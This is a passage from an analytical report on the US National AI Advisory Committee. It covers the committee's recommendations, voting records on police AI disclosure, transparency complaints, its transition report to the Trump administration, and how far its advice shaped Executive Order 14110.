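| Conflict between privacy rules and checks for racial and gender disparities | Safety, trust and rights | Recommendation, May 2024 |
| Worker transition | Work and the workforce | Proceedings only, October 2024 |
| New measures of labour output; worker protections; post-secondary education | Work and the workforce | Nothing |
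| Humanitarian uses | International collaboration | Nothing |
| Standards with allies; help for emerging economies | International collaboration | Nothing new |
| Literacy advice based on the executive order | Education and awareness | Nothing |

The AI futures group had planned to publish findings and recommendations on the economy within six months. The work group had wanted to move beyond retraining towards a "just transition" for workers, and it held a panel on this in April. The panel's proceedings contain no formal recommendation and are available only by email request to NIST.

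Holding a panel on a topic seems to have made a document more likely. Science, safety and worker transition all had panels by April 2024 and each led to a document, while hardware, economic measurement and humanitarian uses had neither a panel nor a document. But the international group held a panel on Latin America and the Caribbean in February and published nothing on the region.

Timing may have mattered more. The main committee published all its recommendations from these plans in May 2024, and no others that year. The only later recommendation in the archive, from September, concerns police AI. Work on advice for the next administration may explain the gap at the end of the year, but not the one in the summer.

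### The report to the Trump administration

The committee discussed an early version of its report to the new administration in December 2024, according to the meeting agenda (NAIAC, 2024). By late January it had a fuller draft, *NAIAC Insights for the Administration of President Donald J. Trump*, with ten focus areas.

| Focus area | Closest earlier work |
|---|---|
| Workforce | The work group's plans on worker transition |
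| Awareness and literacy | The November 2023 recommendation on literacy |
| Education | The education group, though the main proposals are new |
| Science | AI futures' work on science |
| Health | The May 2024 findings on science and medicine |
| Government | Year 1 recommendations on staffing and funding the Initiative Office |
| Small business, entrepreneurs and non-profits | A Year 1 recommendation for a task force on smaller organisations |
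| Governance | The safety and international groups |
| AI for the American people | A September 2023 panel on benefits to society |
| Law enforcement | The law enforcement subcommittee, on a different problem |

Much of the draft reused earlier work. Under governance, the committee repeated its 2023 proposals to promote NIST's framework abroad, create a multilateral research institute and include emerging economies in AI summits. The committee finally made a recommendation on worker transition, which combined training with help obtaining food, health care and housing. The draft still left out hardware development, economic measurement and humanitarian uses.

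The law enforcement item changed the most. The subcommittee's earlier recommendations covered police use of AI, including what agencies should disclose about it. In the draft, the committee instead asked for a plan against criminals who use AI for identity theft, scams, blackmail and stalking. The draft had no separate heading for rights, although the committee mentioned them in several places.

The election clearly influenced the agenda. NAIAC wrote that it had developed the recommendations to align with the administration's stated priorities. It cited three executive orders from Trump's first term and did not mention Executive Order 14110. It also wrote, incorrectly, that Trump had signed the law creating the committee in December 2019. In December 2020, he vetoed the defence bill that contained the law, and Congress overrode the veto.

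After the committee adopted it in January, the report had to go to NIST and the Commerce Secretary before the White House. A person familiar with the report told Nextgov/FCW that the final copy had no release date, but that the committee hoped to share it as soon as possible.

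## How a draft became a recommendation

A working group's draft became a recommendation when the full committee approved it at a public meeting. The steps were drafting, public deliberation, editing, a roll-call vote, publication and delivery, although members sometimes voted before the edits were made.

Delivery is the hardest step to trace. NAIAC opened its Year 1 report with a letter to the President, and the 2025 transition report was to go to NIST first, according to Nextgov/FCW. The short Year 2 texts may have taken a similar route, or the committee may have only posted them on ai.gov.

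### From one report to many short texts

In Year 1 the five groups combined all their work in a single consensus report with 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions. Members discussed a draft in public on 25 April 2023 and released the report in May. A member who objected to part of it could try to change the text or add a separate view to the report's addenda, as Haven and colleagues did with their joint statement on rights.

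In Year 2 the committee met in public nearly every month and adopted short texts one at a time, so members could now support one proposal and oppose or withdraw from another. NAIAC's *Impact* (2024), a two-year summary from May 2024, lists 18 recommendation documents, six findings, two statements and two annual reports. NIST's archive also shows 18 recommendation documents as of that date.

### Who stood behind each document

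| Type | Purpose | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Ask the government to act | The full committee, by vote |
| Finding | Set out what members had learned | Usually the committee, sometimes only a group |
| Statement | Take a position on a current issue, such as existential risk | The committee |
| Proceedings | Report on a panel or discussion | Apparently nobody beyond the speakers |
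| Explanatory text | Explain a subject, such as ways to regulate AI | Varied; the rights group's paper had only its four authors behind it |

The committee may have voted on a document even if it is labeled "non-decisional". NIST applies that label to everything in its archive that isn't filed as a recommendation, including the law enforcement subcommittee's roadmap, which the full committee approved by roll call, and even the Year 1 report, which contains 24 recommended actions.

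The committee was also inconsistent about the rights group's paper. In its Year 2 report, NAIAC listed the paper among findings it had "deliberated on and published", despite the authors' disclaimer.

A draft could change type before publication. NAIAC's *Final Meeting Agenda* (2024), for 2 May, first lists one item as findings and recommendations on "minimum standards" for data transparency when agencies buy AI models. Below it is a replacement, "Findings: Towards Standards for Data Transparency for AI Models". The committee eventually published the text as proceedings.

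NAIAC did not explain the change. Members may have run out of time or failed to agree on what the minimum should be. At the February panel on the subject, two of the four speakers had warned that transparency about data can conflict with privacy.

### The rights group's two texts

The rights group's paper has almost the same title as the committee's October 2023 recommendation, but only the recommendation specifies what agencies should do.

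Haven and colleagues made a three-step argument in the group's paper, which the committee discussed on 12 September:

1. The committee had already recommended that the government adopt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.
2. NIST leaves each user of the framework to decide how much risk to tolerate, so the government must decide this for itself.
3. Civil rights are fundamental to US citizenship, so the government must protect them when it sets that tolerance.

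The four authors supported the third step with a short history that began with the Civil Rights Act of 1866. They also quoted NIST's advice to stop developing and using a system with unacceptable risks until those risks can be managed.

NAIAC kept this argument in the October text but cut the history to a clause and moved the first step to a note on context. Most of the new material is practical. The committee asked agencies to define algorithmic discrimination in their own fields, with examples and guidance for companies. It also asked that regulators have the technical staff to investigate it, perhaps in a specialised office like the one at the Federal Trade Commission.

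The committee's first recommendation opens with a flat rule, firmer than the group's position, that AI cannot be used in ways that violate civil rights. It is softer than the group on what agencies should do about the risk of violations. They may use the "best available technology" to minimise that risk, and "may elect to not use AI at all" if that isn't enough. The group had quoted NIST's stronger advice that use of such a system *should* stop.

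The adopted version omits the authors' names and the disclaimer, but signs of its origin remain. It cites an article by Pasquale, one of the group's four members, and still contains the phrase "This Proposed Recommendation".

The committee probably voted on 19 October. NIST had announced that it would meet that day to report working group findings and "identify actionable recommendations". It is unclear how individual members voted, or whether the softer wording came from the working group or from other members whose support the group needed.

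### Three police recommendations and a roadmap

The votes of 22 February 2024 are much better documented, with roll calls published in NAIAC's minutes. The law enforcement subcommittee's process group had drafted three recommendations on how federal police agencies disclose their use of AI. The subcommittee unanimously approved them, along with a roadmap for its future work, and sent all four texts to the full committee.

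| Text | Approve | Approve with edits | Recused | Absent or no response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 roadmap | 1 | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| Narrow the exception for "common commercial products" | 7 | 11 | 1 (Llorens) | 5 |
| Narrow the exception for "sensitive law enforcement" | 0 | 16 | 1 (Howard) | 7 |
| Require public use policies for high-risk AI | 0 | 15 | 0 | 8 |

Nobody voted no in any of the votes. The first three rows each add up to 24, although the committee had 23 members, because the roll still included Chakraborty, who had left in January. Montgomery is missing from the last roll. Ballantyne, the only person who sat on both the committee and the subcommittee, was absent for all four votes.

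The two exceptions allowed federal agencies to leave common commercial products and sensitive law enforcement uses out of the inventories of AI systems they have to publish. The process group wanted the first exception not to cover police uses that affect people's rights or safety. It wanted the second to apply only where disclosure would substantially undermine investigations or endanger officers or the public.

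The most substantive edit concerned who would check an agency's claim that a use was too sensitive to disclose. Under the draft, the agency would document the claim, have its chief AI officer approve it and submit it to "external review". Members of both bodies agreed to replace that phrase with "oversight", to signal that government officials would do the reviewing. This weakened the proposal as a check on the police, since the original wording could have allowed a reviewer from outside government.

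Danks found a conflict between two of the drafts. One allowed agencies to keep sensitive uses out of the inventory, while another required them to publish a policy for every high-risk use. The members agreed that an agency should write a policy for every high-risk tool but publish it only if the tool belonged in the inventory.

Some suggestions went no further that day. O'Sullivan asked about auditing the inventories regularly and about telling criminal defendants when AI had helped build the case against them. The subcommittee's members suggested working with the committee on an audit proposal for all agencies and said they might take up disclosure to defendants later.

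"Approve with edits" meant that members voted for a text before its final wording was written. They agreed on the changes in discussion and left the subcommittee to write them in. At least one change was made. Members had asked for titles that made clear the aim was more reporting, and both published titles begin "Expand the AI Use Case Inventory". The minutes do not mention any plan for the committee to check the final wording.

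The reasons for the recusals are also unclear. Llorens worked at Microsoft, which has an interest in rules on commercial products, but members from Google, Amazon and IBM voted on the same text. Howard was dean of engineering at Ohio State University, and the minutes don't record why the second exception raised a conflict. At its meeting in May, the committee scheduled a presentation on ethics guidance "to inform conflict decision" alongside its deliberations.

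Publication was slow. NIST's archive dates all three recommendations to February 2024, but in its Year 2 report that May, NAIAC still said they would be published "shortly".

### Drafts that were delayed or disappeared

The subcommittee's approval did not guarantee the committee's. On 5 April the subcommittee voted on another set of drafts, and every vote was six in favour and none against, with three members absent, according to NAIAC. The committee had all of them on its agenda for 2 May, but they fared very differently:

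- **Public summary reports on high-risk police AI:** the committee's recommendation is in NIST's archive for May.
- **Field testing of police AI:** the committee passed the recommendations with edits on 22 July and scheduled a separate vote on the findings for 4 September, according to the September draft agenda from NAIAC (2024). It published the document that month.
- **Statewide archives of body-camera footage for researchers:** the proposal is not in NIST's archive, so the committee probably never adopted it.

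The subcommittee had already tabled one of the three options in the field-testing draft and removed it from the text. That option would have required state and local police to test their tools without explicitly providing any resources. The other two offered them incentives and support for testing.

Federal rules on advisory committees barred the committee from rubber-stamping the subcommittee's work, and this record is decent evidence that it did not do so. It changed drafts, held some back for months and apparently dropped one.

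### The missing votes on the committee's own drafts

This is harder to establish for drafts from the main committee's own groups. On 22 February those groups just reported on their plans, so the roll calls cover only the subcommittee's texts. Six of the nine drafts on the agenda for 2 May came from the main committee, but no minutes of that day's votes appear to be available.

NAIAC's *AI Safety* (May 2024), a set of findings and recommendations, ends with a note that is the closest thing to a record of approval. It lists the six members of the safety, trust and rights group as contributors. According to the note, a quorum of the committee "reviewed and approved this document". It gives no vote count, recusals or edits.

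The agenda allowed little time for deliberation. The committee had two hours and 35 minutes for nine drafts, the groups' updates and the ethics presentation, which left at most about 17 minutes per draft on average. Members could have read the drafts beforehand, and some texts may have needed little discussion. But if the public debate was this short, a group's private meetings would have mattered more.

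NIST recorded many of the meetings, so some of these votes may survive on video. But the written record remained incomplete. On a copy of its web page dated January 2025, NAIAC still promised summaries of three meetings from July to September 2024, including the 22 July meeting where it passed the field-testing recommendations.

### Complaints about openness

The advocacy group CAIDP had complained about missing records since the committee's first year. In a letter of 28 October 2022, CAIDP accused the committee of failing to comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act and made four demands:

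- publish all documents prepared for members or made available to them
- give the public a meaningful chance to take part
- establish the law enforcement subcommittee
- justify hiring a contractor to write the report, or have members write it themselves

CAIDP asked for a formal response by 11 November. It does not mention receiving one, and in March 2023 it told the committee that its concerns "remain" (CAIDP, 2023).

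In its March letter, CAIDP again called for public comment on the draft recommendations. It compared the committee with the task force that planned the National AI Research Resource. That task force had published an interim report in 2022, invited comments for about five weeks, received 24 responses and held a listening session. NAIAC's groups were working on a much broader report without an equivalent consultation.

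Some of this later improved. After the October letter, the committee's website carried the public comments from that month's meeting, though there were only four. According to the Copyright Alliance's *NAIAC Meeting on AI* (2023), a "final draft" of the Year 1 report was public by April 2023, and people could comment before and during the meeting on the 25th. Outsiders then had a text to respond to, though very late. The subcommittee also got its members that month.

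In Year 2, NIST grouped comments by meeting on a public page, *NAIAC Public Comments*, and by May 2024 the agenda linked to the drafts. Speaking time remained short, and NIST reserved about ten minutes for public comments at the December 2023 meeting.

CAIDP's case was strongest on the records of public meetings, which the committee clearly had to make available. Its case for releasing the groups' unfinished drafts was weaker, because the law did not generally require a subgroup to publish material that the full committee had not yet used.

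The complaint about the contractor is harder to judge. In July 2022 NIST announced plans to hire the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, without competitive bidding. NIST argued that only the institute had the combination of skills needed to meet Congress's timetable, according to FedScoop's *Institute for Defense Analyses expected to support National AI Advisory Committee*. Other companies had until 4 August to object.

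According to the notice, as quoted by CAIDP, the institute would do research for the working groups, attend their meetings, turn their conclusions into an outline and draft the report, including its "advice and recommendations". Members would have the final say, approving the outline and later the text, but writing the outline would give the institute a good deal of influence over what they discussed. An optional task was to help the government draft a request for public comments, which was close to what CAIDP wanted.

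The notice shows what NIST planned, but it isn't clear how much of the Year 1 report, if any, the institute wrote. In its Year 2 report, NAIAC thanked five NIST employees and "the staff at our organizations who support our work", but not the institute. The help from members' own staff may be the more serious concern, though CAIDP did not raise it. Those staff worked for companies and advocacy groups with an interest in the outcome, and presumably had not gone through the same conflict-of-interest review as members.

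### Did the advice change policy?

NAIAC said in its May 2024 summary that Executive Order 14110 had "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations", and gave eight examples. Its Year 2 report describes the same eight in more detail, pairing each Year 1 proposal with a "corresponding White House action".

| Year 1 proposal | Executive order | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A chief AI officer in each agency | Each agency must name one | Very close |
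| A council on emerging technology | A White House AI Council | Close, but only for AI |
| A pilot of NIST's risk framework in at least three agencies | Several agencies to adopt the framework | Close |
| Build the National AI Research Resource | Launch a pilot of it | Close |
| Lower immigration barriers, such as visa caps and quotas | Review and modernise immigration routes for AI experts | Same aim, different measures |
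| A digital service academy and more training | Find priority areas for AI talent and hire faster | Same aim, different measures |
| Deeper alliances and a multilateral research institute | Lead work on an international framework for AI | Loose |
| An international coalition on AI and climate | Energy Department partnerships on AI for science, energy and security | Loose |

The report's ninth pair rests on the four members' statement on rights, which the committee as a whole never adopted.

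The proposal for chief AI officers is the best evidence that NAIAC influenced the order, because it was specific and the committee published it about five months earlier. The recommendation on the research resource also closely matches the order, but it is much weaker evidence because NAIAC was endorsing an existing plan, and the White House credited the resource's own task force in the order. The order evidently did not create the multilateral institute, since the committee was still asking for it in January 2025.

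In its Year 2 report, NAIAC summarised its December 2023 recommendation as a call for the government to "implement a U.S. AI Safety Institute inside NIST", and noted that the White House had now implemented it. But the recommendation could not have caused the institute's launch, because NIST had already launched it in November, according to NAIAC's own paper on AI safety.

The recommendation is titled *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute*, so the committee may have meant it as advice on how to set up an institute that NIST had already announced. Officials might also have heard members' views before the vote. In either case, the claim that the White House implemented the recommendation would need evidence of what officials changed after reading it, which NAIAC did not give.

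Even when the advice came first, a match shows only that the committee and the White House wanted similar things. Both could have taken an idea from the same source, such as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose proposals the committee had reused. Members also heard from officials and worked with NIST staff, so they could have recommended something the government was already planning.

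NAIAC made this problem worse by listing only the proposals that resembled the order. The report recommended 24 actions, and the order was long and covered much of federal AI policy, so some overlap was likely even if nobody at the White House had read the report.

Better evidence would come from the people who drafted the policy, or from documents in which they cited the committee. In its Year 2 report, NAIAC said that a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, had cited its work as a foundation. Such a citation would show that the bill's drafters knew of the committee's advice, though they might have written the same bill without it.
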